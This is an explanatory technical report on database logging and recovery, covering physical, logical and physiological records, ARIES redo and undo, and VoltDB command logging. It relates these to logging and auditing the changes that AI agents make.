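# Levels of logging: from database recovery logs to records of what AI agents changed

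## What does it mean to log a change at a physical, logical or semantic level?

In computing, a log is a file to which a program adds entries at the end without changing earlier ones. Each entry, called a log record, describes one event, and the records appear in the order the events happened. Database systems have kept logs since the 1970s to repair their data after a failure. In *A Survey of B-Tree Logging and Recovery Techniques*, Graefe (2012) compares the database log to a ship's logbook, which records every significant movement of the ship.

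A log record can give the bytes that changed on disk, the old and new contents of the table row that changed, the command that made the change, or the reason someone wanted it. The log's designer has to choose among these, and each choice makes some later uses of the log easy and others impossible. Database researchers have studied the consequences for decades. People who build AI agents, in which a language model edits files, updates databases and acts in people's accounts, now face the same choice. Someone may later want to reverse what an agent did, or to find out whether it should have done it.

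### One update, four records

Suppose a bank keeps a table of accounts, and an update takes the balance of account 17 from 1,000 to 900. Any of these could go into the log:

| Description | Content of the record |
|---|---|
| Bytes | Page 52, offset 310: old bytes 03 E8, new bytes 03 84 |
| Row values | Account 17: balance was 1,000, is now 900 |
| Command | Subtract 100 from the balance of account 17 |
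| Reason | The customer paid a bill |

A page is a fixed-length block of storage, usually a few thousand bytes, that a database reads and writes as a unit. The offset is a position inside the page. The bytes are written in hexadecimal (base 16), where 03 E8 is 1,000 and 03 84 is 900.

The byte record is exact, but it works only while account 17 is at offset 310 of page 52. Databases move rows when a full page splits in two or when they close a gap. After such a move, writing 03 84 at the old position would damage whatever is now there. The row and command records still apply because they identify the account without giving its location.

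Nobody could work out the reason from the other three records, since a bank charge, the correction of an error or a theft would also take the balance from 1,000 to 900. The reason also doesn't give an amount, so nobody could rebuild the balance from it.

### Crashes, redo and undo

A transaction is a group of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. The usual example is a money transfer. *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) gives a short program for one, which subtracts an amount from one account, adds it to another, inserts a line into a history table and then commits. Once a transaction has committed, its changes must survive any later failure. If something goes wrong before it commits, the database must undo all its changes.

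When a database program crashes, for example because of a power cut or a bug, the contents of main memory are lost but the data on disk remains. Databases usually change a page in memory first and copy it to disk later, at a time that depends more on free memory than on the progress of any transaction. After a crash, some pages on disk may therefore lack changes from transactions that had already committed. The database must apply those changes again, which is called redo. Other pages may contain changes from transactions that never finished, such as a transfer that had taken 100 out of account 17 but not yet added it to another account. The database must reverse those changes, which is called undo.

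Neither is possible unless the log is ahead of the data. Write-ahead logging therefore requires the record of a change to be in safe storage before the changed page overwrites the old one. Haerder and Reuter add that the information for redo must be in the log before the database confirms the commit to the program that asked for it. Logging this way also makes commits faster. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a manual page for the PostgreSQL database, argues that the database need not write its data pages to disk at every commit, because it can redo any missing changes from the log.

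Recovery can itself crash and start over, so a database may apply the same log record twice. Applying "set the balance to 900" twice does no harm, but applying "subtract 100" twice lowers the balance to 800 instead of 900. An operation is idempotent when applying it several times has the same effect as applying it once. Setting a value is idempotent and subtracting is not, so a database that logs subtractions needs a way to tell whether a page already contains a given change. ARIES, a recovery method that IBM researchers published in 1992, uses a number in each page for this. Agents have the same problem. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, an action on the outside world and the record of its result are two separate steps. A crash between them can leave a call that somebody has to reconcile or repeat, and repeating it is safe only if the call is idempotent.

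Logged commands must also be deterministic, meaning that they give the same result every time they run from the same state with the same inputs. "Subtract 100" meets this requirement, but "add interest at today's rate" does so only if the record also holds the rate. Otherwise, running it again next week could produce a balance the account never had.

### Two distinctions

Haerder and Reuter classify logging by two criteria, which they describe as "not fully orthogonal", rather than ranking bytes, rows and commands on a single scale from low to high.

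One way to classify logging is by what the log records. Physical logging records part of the stored bit pattern, and logical logging records operators and their arguments at some higher level. Most later writers use "logical" a little more loosely, for any record that describes the change in terms of rows or operations without a storage location. That looser sense is also the useful one for agents.

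The other criterion is whether the record holds a state or a transition. State logging keeps the values before or after the change. Transition logging keeps whatever turned one into the other. Applied to the bank account, their classification looks like this:

| | State | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Old bytes 03 E8, new bytes 03 84 | The difference between them, 00 6C |
| Logical | (empty) | Subtract 100 from the balance of account 17 |

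In the physical transition entry, the "difference" is the exclusive-or of the old and new bytes, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ. Applying 00 6C to either the old or the new bytes gives the other, so a single entry serves for both redo and undo. A small change to a large page gives a difference that is nearly all zeros, which compresses well.

Haerder and Reuter classify a record that holds the old and new values of a row as logical transition, although it seems to belong in the cell they leave empty. Their example comes from System R, IBM's experimental database. They reason that every such record implies the same general operator, "change this row from the old value to the new one", which System R never had to write down.

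That is defensible, but it puts "1,000 became 900" and "subtract 100" in the same box, and the two behave very differently in recovery. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES*, draw the line elsewhere. They use "value or state logging" for methods that keep before-images and after-images of the data, and operation logging for records such as "subtract 3 from field 4 of record 10". On that division, which departs from the 1983 table, choosing between row values and a command is a choice between state and transition. Both are logical, since neither depends on where the row sits. (The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader of the originals should expect it: Mohan and colleagues say "physically" of a record that keeps the old and new values of a field.)

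By Haerder and Reuter's rough estimates, logging whole pages before and after each change adds a lot of work in normal running but little in recovery. Logging commands adds very little work in normal running and a moderate amount in recovery, because the database has to run the statements again. The database must also be in working order to run them. It can't rely on "Subtract 100 from account 17" if the crash left the index that leads to account 17 half-written, whereas it can copy logged bytes onto a page whatever state the page is in. Commands can also be hard to undo. Adding 100 reverses "Subtract 100", but a command that sets the balance to 900 can't be reversed unless the old balance of 1,000 was also saved.

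The reason for the change appears in neither row of the table. Haerder and Reuter define log data as redundant information that a database collects solely to recover from failures, and recovery doesn't require the reason. Their transfer program records the business event in the history table as ordinary data, which the recovery log protects just as it protects the balances. The word "level" is therefore slightly misleading for the semantic case. Bytes, rows and commands are different ways to describe the same change, while the reason is a separate claim about it that can be false even when every other record is correct.

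### What "semantics" means in ARIES

ARIES stands for Algorithm for Recovery and Isolation Exploiting Semantics. "Semantics" here refers to properties of operations, above all that some of them give the same result in any order. ARIES does not log what changes mean to the business.

Suppose account 17 holds 1,000. One transaction subtracts 100 and a second subtracts 50, leaving 850. Then the first transaction fails before either has committed. Restoring the old value from the first transaction's log record would set the balance to 1,000 and erase the second transaction's change. Adding 100 gives the correct balance, 950. Reversing a change with a new, opposite action is called compensation. Applying the exclusive-or, 00 6C, to the bytes for 850 gives 830, which matches no combination of the two transactions.

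Databases that log only values avoid the problem by locking, so the second transaction has to wait until the first has finished. Mohan and colleagues wanted to avoid this wait because many transactions in a bank add to and subtract from the same branch totals. Their method therefore allows the log to record operations as well as values. For this to work, the designers must know that subtractions commute, but no one needs to know that a particular subtraction was a customer paying a bill.

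"Semantic" has yet another meaning in work on agents. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic transaction" for a boundary around a whole agent task. The system holds back outgoing messages and keeps file changes provisional until it has examined the task's steps together. The phrase describes the unit that the system checks and commits, which need not include a written explanation.

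### Agents, and the word "intent"

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only produces output. The software around it, the harness, calls the model, runs the tools it requests and feeds the results back. A tool call is the model's request to run a named function with given arguments. In one example from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared format for connecting models to tools, the request is for the tool "search" with the query "otters". An agent at the bank might request "adjust_balance" with account 17 and −100.

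The state delta is the difference between a resource before and after an action. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) uses the term for the subset of fields whose values change. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents on what they changed, compares two snapshots of each table and lists the rows the agent inserted, deleted or updated. In the bank example, it would list one updated row, whose value changed from 1,000 to 900. Calls pass through the harness, so it is a natural place to log them. In the service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness adds each event to an append-only log stored outside itself. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

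Many agent logs contain something called "intent", which usually holds the tool call rather than the reason for it. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to put each "intention" into a durable log before executing it, and explains in brackets that this means intended commands. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has an "Intent" field for the tool's name and arguments. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, because that reasoning varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be something the provider's contract forbids customers to log. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), models likewise "express the intent to call a tool". Chen and colleagues use the word in both senses. A transaction's "intents" are the typed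 operations that the agent requested, but one of the conditions for committing is the user's current intent, which is much closer to a reason.

Because one word is used in so many ways, this report calls the sentence that gives the reason for a change the "statement of purpose". For example, "The customer paid a bill" is a statement of purpose, but "Subtract 100 from account 17" only describes the operation, even if it appears in a field marked "Intent".

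### Two uses for a record

People keep records of changes to replay or undo work, and to check it. *AgentRewind* (2026) records every model call and tool call. When a user rewinds to an earlier point, it supplies the recorded results without running the tools again, then restores the files from a saved version. The Agent Flight Recorder is meant for checking work. Each of its records includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so an outsider can detect later edits, though Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee that every event reached the recorder.

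One log can be both a means of repair after a failure and an audit trail, and Balakrishnan and colleagues treat theirs this way. But the two uses require different information. To undo or replay a change, a program needs the old and new values, or a deterministic command with all its inputs. A person checking the change needs something to compare it with, such as the request the agent was working on or the rule that applied. The entry "Account 17: 1,000 to 900" is enough to restore the balance, but it doesn't show an auditor whether the 100 should have left the account.

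## How does ARIES combine page-level redo with logical undo?

ARIES redoes a change on the exact page where it first happened, but it undoes a change by finding the affected row or key wherever it is now. Some older systems instead used the same description of a change for both redo and undo.

The difference matters most in an index. Databases usually build indexes as B-trees, which keep their keys in sorted order in leaf pages. Pages above the leaves direct a search to the right leaf. When a leaf is full, the database splits it by moving the upper half of its keys to a new page and adding an entry for that page to the page above. A split can therefore move a key that an unfinished transaction has inserted.

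### Three ways to log an insertion

A page has a small directory of slots near its header, and each slot holds the position of one row. Other parts of the database can refer to a row as "page 7, slot 4" without knowing its offset. Deletions leave gaps between rows, and compaction closes the gaps by sliding the rows together and updating the directory. This changes many bytes but doesn't change the result of any query.

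Graefe separates physical, logical and physiological logging by what each must record about such events:

| | Inserting a row | Compacting a page |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The row's bytes and their offset, plus the changed bytes in the page header and slot directory | The complete page, perhaps with its free space zeroed and compressed |
| Logical | The row and its key, without a page or an offset | Nothing |
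| Physiological | The page, and the row with its slot or key | Usually nothing |

Physical logging is expensive for compaction, where it has to copy a whole page to describe a change that no user could notice. Logical logging produces the smallest log, but to redo an insertion the database must first search the index for the right page, and after a crash the index may be in pieces. Graefe calls recovery from such a log "rather complex and possibly inefficient", and wrote in 2012 that commercial production systems had not used it. (Command logging, which records even less, is a separate case.)

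Modern systems chose a compromise called physiological logging, which Gray and Reuter, quoted by Graefe, describe as "physical to a page, logical within a page". To redo an insertion, the database goes straight to page 7 because the log record contains that page's identifier. It then inserts the row into the page's current layout, compacting the page first if the row doesn't fit. The row may end up at a different offset from before the crash, but the page will hold the same rows.

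The word "usually" is in the table because of ghost records. Many databases delete a row by marking it invalid, and a later compaction reclaims the space. Graefe calls the row a "ghost record" until then. If a compaction removes only some of the ghost records, the database must log which ones. Otherwise a compaction during recovery could remove a different set, and later log records that refer to rows by slot number would apply to the wrong rows.

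IMS, an older IBM database, locked and logged ranges of bytes, so it couldn't move rows freely within a page. Free space became fragmented, and operators frequently had to run reorganisation programs, which made the data less available to users. To avoid this, Mohan and colleagues identify a row by its page and slot, so ARIES can move rows within a page without logging the movement.

### Log sequence numbers

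Physiological records are not idempotent, since inserting key 25 into page 7 twice would leave two copies of it. Every log record has a log sequence number (LSN), which is higher than that of any earlier record and is typically the record's address in the log. To guard against applying a change twice, ARIES stores in each page the LSN of the record for the latest change to that page, called the page LSN.

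To change a row, the database latches the page, which briefly keeps other threads away from the copy in memory. It makes the change, appends the log record, writes the record's LSN into the page and releases the latch. Because the database holds the latch throughout, the log records for a page are in the same order as the changes. A page LSN of 20 therefore means the page contains every logged change to it up to record 20 and none after.

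So the database can decide whether to redo a change with a single comparison. If the record's LSN is greater than the page LSN, the page lacks the change, so the database applies it and sets the page LSN to the record's LSN. Otherwise it leaves the page alone. A record of an agent's work could use a file's version number in much the same way. The page LSN also helps enforce write-ahead logging, because before the database copies a page to disk, it makes sure the log on disk extends at least to the page LSN.

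### Analysis, redo and undo

During normal operation, ARIES periodically writes a checkpoint to the log. The checkpoint lists the active transactions and the "dirty" pages, which have changes in memory that may not be on disk. For each dirty page, it also gives the earliest log record whose change could be missing from the disk copy. ARIES doesn't have to write the pages themselves to disk at a checkpoint, so transactions can continue while it makes one.

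After a crash, recovery reads the log three times. The first pass, analysis, reads forward from the last complete checkpoint and updates the two lists. It determines which transactions the database must roll back (Mohan and colleagues call them losers) and where in the log it must start redoing changes. IBM's implementation for its OS/2 operating system left out this pass and collected the same information during redo.

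The redo pass reads forward again and applies every change that the LSN test shows is missing from its page, including the losers' changes and any reversals already under way before the crash. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history. When the pass ends, the pages are in the state they were in at the moment of the crash. The undo pass then reads backwards and reverses the losers' changes, the most recent first. It doesn't need the LSN test, because after redo every change it will reverse is on its page.

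ARIES redoes a loser's changes before undoing them, even though this seems wasteful, because Mohan and colleagues show that skipping them fails once two transactions can have changes on the same page. System R and DB2, a later IBM database, did skip them, redoing only the changes of transactions that had committed or were about to. The bank example shows how this fails.

Suppose account 17 holds 1,000 on a disk page with LSN 10. Transaction T1 subtracts 100 in log record 20, then T2 subtracts 50 in record 30 and commits. The system crashes before T1 commits. A database that redoes only T2's change gets 950 and sets the page LSN to 30. Because 30 is higher than 20, the undo pass treats T1's change as already on the page and adds back 100 that redo never subtracted, so the balance becomes 1,050. ARIES redoes both subtractions, which gives 850, then adds back T1's 100 for the correct balance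 of 950.

Undoing before redoing doesn't help either. Suppose the page had reached the disk after T1's change, with a balance of 900 and LSN 20. Undo adds 100, logs this as a new record and raises the page LSN to that record's number, which is higher than 30. Redo then skips T2's committed subtraction, and the balance stays at 1,000.

DB2 avoided the problem by locking whole pages, so T2 could not have touched the page until T1 had finished. This makes recovery simpler. But in an index, one leaf page typically describes rows in hundreds of data pages, and Mohan and colleagues judged that locking so much at once was "just not acceptable". Mohan later described repeating history as an important paradigm of the method in *Repeating History Beyond ARIES* (1999).

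### A key that moves before its transaction fails

Indexes make undo harder because the entry to be undone may no longer be on the page named in the log record. The example below has the same structure as one in Mohan and Levine's *ARIES/IM*, an extension of ARIES for indexes. Page 7 is a leaf with room for four keys (real leaves hold tens to thousands), and it starts with keys 8, 15 and 22. Page 3 is its parent.

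| LSN | Transaction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | T1 | Insert key 25 in page 7 |
| 20 | T2 | Split page 7: move keys 22 and 25 to page 9, and add page 9 to page 3 |
| 30 | T2 | Insert key 12 in page 7 |
| 40 | T2 | Commit |

Page 7 was full, so T2 had to split it before inserting key 12. A real system would write several records for the split, generally one for each page, but here record 20 stands for all of them.

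Then the system crashes. Page 7 last went to disk with LSN 10, so the disk copy holds 8, 15, 22 and 25. The database never wrote page 9 to disk, and the disk copy of page 3 has no entry for page 9. Because T2 committed, all four log records are safely stored. Analysis finds that T2 committed and T1 did not.

The redo pass starts at record 10:

| Record | Page | Page LSN before | Action | Keys on the page afterwards |
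|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 | Skip, since the change is already there | 8, 15, 22, 25 |
| 20 | 7 | 10 | Remove 22 and 25 | 8, 15 |
| 20 | 9 | 0 (new page) | Add 22 and 25 | 22, 25 |
| 20 | 3 | Below 20 | Add the entry for page 9 | (parent page) |
| 30 | 7 | 20 | Insert 12 | 8, 12, 15 |

Record 40 changes no page. Redo has now rebuilt what was in memory when the system failed, including T1's uncommitted key 25. It found each page directly from the log, without searching the tree.

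To roll back T1, the database must undo record 10, the insertion of key 25 in page 7. Key 25 is no longer in page 7, so the database searches for it from the top of the tree, as an ordinary query would. Page 3 points to page 9, where the database finds the key and deletes it. This leaves 8, 12 and 15 in page 7 and 22 in page 9.

If the database undid T1's insertion by restoring an image of page 7 saved before it, page 7 would again hold 8, 15 and 22. T2's key 12 would be lost, although T2 had committed. Key 22 would be in both pages, and key 25, the only key the undo should have removed, would still be in page 9. Restoring only the bytes where key 25 was stored would also be unsafe, because T2's key 12 may now occupy that space.

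If T2 had also failed, the database would delete key 12 but leave the split in place. Mohan and Levine's method never undoes a completed split, because other transactions may have changed the pages since, and moving the keys back could wipe out those changes. If a split was only half finished at the crash, the database reverses it page by page. This is safe because other transactions had to wait for the split to finish before they could change the affected leaves.

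### Compensation log records

When ARIES deletes key 25 from page 9, it logs the deletion in record 50, a compensation log record. The record contains the page number, so if the system crashes again before page 9 reaches the disk, the next recovery can redo the deletion on that page without another search. Recovery treats the deletion like any other page change.

ARIES never undoes a compensation log record. Each one contains a pointer to the transaction's next record to undo, the one before the record it reversed. T1 had no earlier record, so the pointer in record 50 is empty and T1's rollback is complete. After a second crash, recovery finds record 50, redoes the deletion if page 9 lacks it, and has nothing left to undo for T1. If record 50 was lost in the crash, write-ahead logging ensures that the deletion never reached the disk, and recovery starts T1's rollback again.

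Mohan and colleagues illustrate the pointers with a longer example. A transaction makes changes 1 to 4 on one page, rolls back 4 and 3, then makes changes 5 and 6 before the system crashes. The log therefore contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 4′, 3′, 5, 6, where 4′ and 3′ are the compensation log records. The page had reached the disk after change 2, so redo applies the other six in order. Undo reverses 6 and 5, then reaches 3′, which points to 2. The four records between 2 and 5 already cancel out, so undo goes straight to 2 and reverses it, then 1.

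Earlier systems lacked the pointer or didn't use it this way. DB2 and Tandem's Encompass undid their compensation records and had to log those undos too. If recovery kept failing, the number of log records could grow exponentially in the worst case. IMS ignored compensation records during undo but could write the same ones again after each failure, so the number could grow linearly. According to Mohan and colleagues, these problems had hurt real customers. In ARIES, a rollback normally writes one compensation record for each change it reverses, however often the system crashes. Because this number is known in advance, the OS/2 version could reserve enough log space to roll back every running transaction.

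Compensation records also let one log combine page-level redo with logical undo. Suppose a value starts at 0. T1 adds 1, T2 adds 2, T1 rolls back and T2 commits, so the value should be 2. The log holds the new value for redo and the operation for undo, so T1's record has the new value 1 and T2's has 3. System R wrote no compensation records and would have skipped T1 as a rolled-back transaction, so with this log it would have restored T2's value, 3. ARIES logs T1's rollback as a third change, with the new value 2, and replays all three changes, which restores the value to 2.

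### Why redo and undo work differently

Redo begins with an inconsistent database. In the example, the disk had page 7 from before the split, no page 9, and a parent with no entry for page 9, so a search for key 25 would have gone to page 7. Searching the tree to redo a change would mean relying on the structure being repaired. Page-level redo avoids this by going directly to the page. It also doesn't depend on the catalogue (the database's description of its own tables), which may be out of date too.

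Page-level redo also lets the database recover each page separately. If one page is damaged, the database can take an old copy from a backup and apply the log records for that page alone. System R, which didn't log index changes, might have to rebuild an entire index because of one bad page. After a crash, several threads can divide up the pages and redo them in parallel, as long as one thread handles all the records for a given page in their original order. Redo has to be exact because later log records depend on it. For example, record 30 puts key 12 into page 7, which works only if the split has already made room.

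When the undo pass begins, redo has usually made the tree usable again, but other transactions have worked on the same pages since T1's change. T1 holds a lock on key 25 until it ends, so no other transaction can have deleted that key or relied on it. T1 holds no such lock on page 7, so restoring the whole page could erase other transactions' changes. Logical undo therefore reverses only T1's change to the key, which the lock protects.

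ARIES also uses logical undo outside indexes. Databases keep a rough map of how full each page is, perhaps in steps of 25%. In an example from Mohan and colleagues, T1 takes a page from 23% to 27% full, which changes the map entry from 0% to 25%. T2 then fills the page to 35%, which doesn't change the entry. If T1 rolls back, the page is still 31% full, so restoring the entry to 0% would be wrong. ARIES therefore logs the map change for redo only, and during rollback it checks the page's current state to decide whether to change the entry.

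Logical undo has costs. The database can't tell in advance which page an undo will affect, so it can't always prepare the compensation record while part of the data is offline. Undo threads can't divide the work by page as redo threads do, because some compensations fall on pages that the transaction's log records never mentioned. Graefe divides undo by transaction instead. Mohan and Levine also try the cheap way first. Their method goes to the page in the log record and searches the tree only if it has to, which happens in four situations:

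- The page no longer has room for a key that undo must put back.
- The key has moved, or the page is no longer a leaf.
- It isn't clear whether a deleted key still belongs on that page.
- Removing the key would leave the page empty.

ARIES uses logical undo as the general rule because it guarantees a correct result, but it undoes a change directly on the original page whenever that gives the same result. The textbook slides of Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan describe the combination as "page oriented redo" and "logical undo".

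Logical undo runs into trouble when it needs to search the tree while an unfinished page split has left the tree broken. Suppose T3 is splitting a page higher up, and the unfinished split has made leaf page 6 unreachable from the top. T1 deletes a key from page 6, T2 fills the free space and commits, and then the system crashes. To undo T1's deletion, the database must put the key back, but page 6 is full and has to split, which requires a search from the top. That search fails because undo works backwards and hasn't yet reached T3's split. Much of the difficulty of logical undo lies in the precautions that transactions must take during normal running to prevent such failures. In Mohan and Levine's method, a deletion sets a bit in the page, and a later insertion that finds the bit set must first make sure that no split is in progress.

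### Content and representation

ARIES handles the split by writing a dummy compensation record, which changes no data but points to the log record before the split. A rollback that reaches the dummy record skips the whole split. Mohan and colleagues call the protected group of changes a nested top action. The technique is meant for particular cases. Multilevel transactions, which Gerhard Weikum and others developed around the same time, generalize the idea.

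In that scheme, as Graefe describes it, each transaction runs at one of several levels of abstraction. A higher-level transaction calls as many lower-level transactions as it needs, and each of these either completes or has no effect. To roll back, the higher-level transaction calls new lower-level transactions that reverse its effects. For example, "insert key 25 in the index" is a key-level operation carried out by page-level changes. Its opposite, "delete key 25 from the index", is also a key-level operation and may change different pages.

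The same set of keys can be stored in many different arrangements of pages. In *MLR*, Lomet's recovery method for multi-level systems, aborting a transaction must return the database to the set of keys it had before, but any arrangement of pages that represents those keys is acceptable. The log record that marks an operation as complete also contains the inverse operation needed to undo it.

Lomet adds that an inverse operation can only undo an operation that finished. If the system crashes halfway through an insertion, "delete key 25" is not a valid undo, because the index may be in a state that no complete operation would have produced. The database must reverse the individual page changes instead. Recovery therefore repeats history at the lowest level, undoes the operations that were interrupted there, and only then runs inverse operations at the level above.

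Each level lets more transactions run at once, because the database can release page locks as soon as an operation finishes and keep only the lock on the key. The designer of a level has to supply an inverse for every operation and work out which operations conflict. Lomet allows a simpler layer, without inverses of its own, where that effort isn't worthwhile.

Graefe finds that two levels are enough for most databases. User transactions change the content, which is what a query can return, while system transactions change only its representation, for example by splitting a page. When T2 finds page 7 full, it starts a system transaction that splits the page and commits independently. T2 then continues its insertion. The database doesn't need to force the system transaction's commit record to disk, because no user is waiting for confirmation that the split is durable. If T2 later commits,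 its commit record follows the split's records in the same log, so forcing it to disk saves them too. Graefe considers this a more principled design than ARIES's dummy records. That seems fair, although a dummy record takes about as much log space as a commit record would.

The same division applies to the rollback of T1. The rollback leaves the set of keys as it would have been without T1, but page 9 remains.

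### What an auditor can learn from such a log

An ARIES log record has fields for its LSN, its type, the transaction, the transaction's previous record, the page, and the data needed for redo or undo. A compensation record also has a pointer to the next record to undo. From the example's log, an auditor could establish that T1 inserted key 25, that T2 inserted key 12 and committed, and that recovery later deleted key 25. No field identifies the person or program behind T1 or the reason for the insertion. The transaction's identifier groups its changes, but it can be traced to a user only if the database stores that link elsewhere.

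The log also doesn't record why the transaction was rolled back. A transaction can fail because the user cancelled it, it broke a rule such as a ban on duplicate keys, it was in a deadlock (two transactions each waiting for the other), or the power went off. The compensation record for key 25 could be identical in all four cases.

Even the facts in the log can be misread. Record 20 looks like the deletion of keys 22 and 25 from page 7, but the split only moved them. Counting deletions from page changes would therefore include two that no user asked for. The techniques that keep logs small can also remove evidence. With ghost records, the log entry for a deletion may only show a marker changing from valid to invalid, without the row's old contents. When a database builds a new index, it may log which pages it allocated but not what it put in them. Mohan and colleagues also allow old log records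 to be discarded once there are suitable backups and recovery no longer needs them, which may be long before an auditor wants to see them.

Graefe describes how a system transaction's first log record can include the transaction's purpose, such as "split the B-tree node in disk page 4711", so that recovery can finish the split after a crash instead of reversing it. This is possible because the database has the code that splits pages, and because the user doesn't care whether the split happens. A user transaction is harder to finish, since the program that was running it is outside the database. Mohan and colleagues suggest that ARIES could roll a loser back only as far as its latest savepoint, a point the transaction has marked to return to, and then restart the program from there. The log would also have to hold enough information to restore the program's state, because knowing that a customer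 was paying a bill would not be enough to continue the payment.

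## What is gained and lost by logging commands instead of changes?

VoltDB, a commercial database that keeps its data in main memory, can finish a user's interrupted transaction after a crash because it has a copy of the transaction's program. Applications register their transactions in advance as stored procedures, small programs that run within the database server. To start a transaction, an application sends a procedure's name and the values it should use. The server can run the transaction again from the name and values alone, so VoltDB logs those instead of the changed rows. This is called command logging, which VoltDB's manual page *Command Logging and Recovery* describes as logging "the invocations, not the consequences".

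### One record per transaction

Suppose a procedure called Transfer makes the bank's money transfer and adds its line to the history table. For a transfer of 100 from account 17 to account 42, a log of row changes needs three records. A command log needs one, "Transfer, 17, 42, 100", along with a transaction number, a log sequence number, a checksum to detect damage and a few other identifiers. If another procedure pays interest on a million accounts, the row log gains a million records and the command log still gains one.

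Malviya (2012), in *Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases*, explained how VoltDB does this and measured the costs. (OLTP, online transaction processing, means handling many short transactions such as orders and payments.)

A list of commands determines the final data only if their order is fixed. VoltDB divides its tables into partitions and gives each one to a single thread, which runs that partition's transactions one after another. When a transaction involves several partitions, the threads agree on its place in a single global order. Malviya expects command logging to work in databases that interleave transactions too, as long as running the logged commands one at a time would give the same result. Strict two-phase locking, in which transactions hold their locks until they end, guarantees this if the commands are rerun in commit order, but some other schemes, such as serializable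 snapshot isolation, do not.

Recovery has three steps:

1. Load the latest snapshot, a copy of the database on disk that contains the changes of committed transactions only.
2. Rebuild the indexes, which the snapshot leaves out.
3. Run every transaction that the snapshot doesn't include, in the original order.

VoltDB needs no undo pass. It keeps the information for rolling back a running transaction in memory and discards it when the transaction ends. If a crash interrupts a transaction whose command is already on disk, recovery runs the transaction from the beginning. After each new snapshot, VoltDB deletes the older commands, so a command log is no more permanent than an ARIES log.

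### Determinism and outside effects

Because recovery reruns the procedures, they must be deterministic. VoltDB's *Designing Stored Procedures to Access the Database* tells programmers not to read the system clock, files or the network inside a procedure. It also tells them not to keep information in the program's variables between runs, because VoltDB doesn't guarantee that it will still be there.

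Programmers can still use such data if a replay will use the same values. An application can look up today's interest rate and pass it to the procedure as a parameter, so that the rate goes into the log with the command. For times and random numbers, VoltDB provides functions that calculate a value from the transaction's number, which is the same on replay.

VoltDB can also run several copies of each partition, all executing the same commands. If their results differ, it reports possible data corruption and shuts down all but one copy. The database keeps running, but any further machine failure will stop it. With only one copy, VoltDB has no other results to compare, so a procedure that behaves differently on replay could produce a wrong balance without any warning.

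Keeping the network out of procedures also prevents replay from repeating effects outside the database. If Transfer emailed the customer each time, replaying an hour of commands would send that hour's emails again. Redo in ARIES can't do this, since it applies recorded changes to pages and runs none of the application's code. Rerunning an agent's tool calls could also repeat their outside effects.

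### Malviya's comparison

Malviya ran VoltDB on one 8-core server with no logging, with command logging, and with a version of ARIES adapted to main memory. A main-memory database has no disk pages to refer to, so this version identifies each changed row by its table and primary key, and logs the new values of the changed columns. This is logical logging of row values, so the experiment compares logging commands with logging row values, and doesn't test the page-based ARIES of 1992.

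Malviya used two workloads. Voter simulates a telephone vote, and its only procedure inserts one row. TPC-C, a standard benchmark, simulates a company that takes and delivers orders, and some of its transactions change ten or more rows in a single table.

| | Voter | TPC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Command log per transaction | 55 bytes | 50 to 170 bytes |
| Row log per transaction | 81 bytes | About 10 times the command log |
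| Peak throughput with commands | About 1.2 times that with rows | About 1.5 times that with rows |
| Replay with commands | About 5 times slower | About 1.5 times slower |

VoltDB ran almost as fast with command logging as with no logging. Replaying commands was slower than replaying logged rows because it repeated the original work. VoltDB replayed about 100,000 Voter transactions per second from commands, roughly its top speed in normal operation, and about 500,000 from rows. These figures exclude the time to read the log from disk, which added less than 1% for commands but about 30% for Voter's row log, so the actual gap was somewhat smaller.

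Much of the slowdown from row logging in normal running comes from the processor time needed to build a record for every changed row, rather than from the log's larger size. Malviya tested the effect of size by cutting off each transaction's row records at 50 or 100 bytes, about the size of a command record. The shortened log was useless for recovery, but throughput rose only slightly.

Malviya also added up to 10 milliseconds of computation to each transaction without changing what it wrote. With 1 extra millisecond, the throughput advantage of command logging shrank to less than 5% on Voter and 12% on TPC-C. At 10 milliseconds, it was 2% or less on both. Replay from commands became orders of magnitude slower because the database had to repeat the added computation, whereas replay from a row log needs only the results. Command logging therefore suits short transactions that change many rows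 better than long calculations that change few.

Malviya recommended command logging for modern high-throughput databases. The recommendation depends on failures being rare (once a week or less, by Malviya's estimate) and on other copies of the data taking over while a failed machine recovers.

### Mixing commands and data

Failures are harder to ignore in a large cluster, where one machine or another fails often. With command logging, a failed machine's rows may depend on rows held by others, so all the machines have to return to the last snapshot and replay every transaction in order. With row records, only the failed machine has to recover, using its own log.

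*Adaptive Logging* (Yao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) first avoids unnecessary replay by adding a "footprint" to the log, which lists the rows each transaction read or changed. Recovery can use the footprints to identify the transactions that affect the lost data and to run transactions unrelated to each other in parallel. On the TPC-C benchmark, a footprint averaged 450 bytes, compared with 3 kilobytes for a full data record.

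Long chains of dependent transactions remained slow to recover. If one transaction changes x, a second uses x to calculate y, and a third changes y, the database must rerun all three to recover y. If the log also holds the value that the second transaction gave y, the database can start from that value and rerun only the third. Yao and colleagues therefore log commands for most transactions and log data only where it would shorten recovery most.

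They estimate the benefit as follows. Suppose a later transaction B depends on an earlier transaction A. A data record for A would save this much time when recovering B:

saving = (time to rerun everything B depends on) − (time to rerun transactions between A and B that change the same values as A) − (time to load A's data record)

The benefit of logging A's data is the sum of these savings over all later transactions, divided by the overhead of writing the record. The user sets a limit on extra writing. Choosing the best set of transactions within that limit resembles the knapsack problem, and finding an exact solution would be impractical even if the database knew every future transaction.

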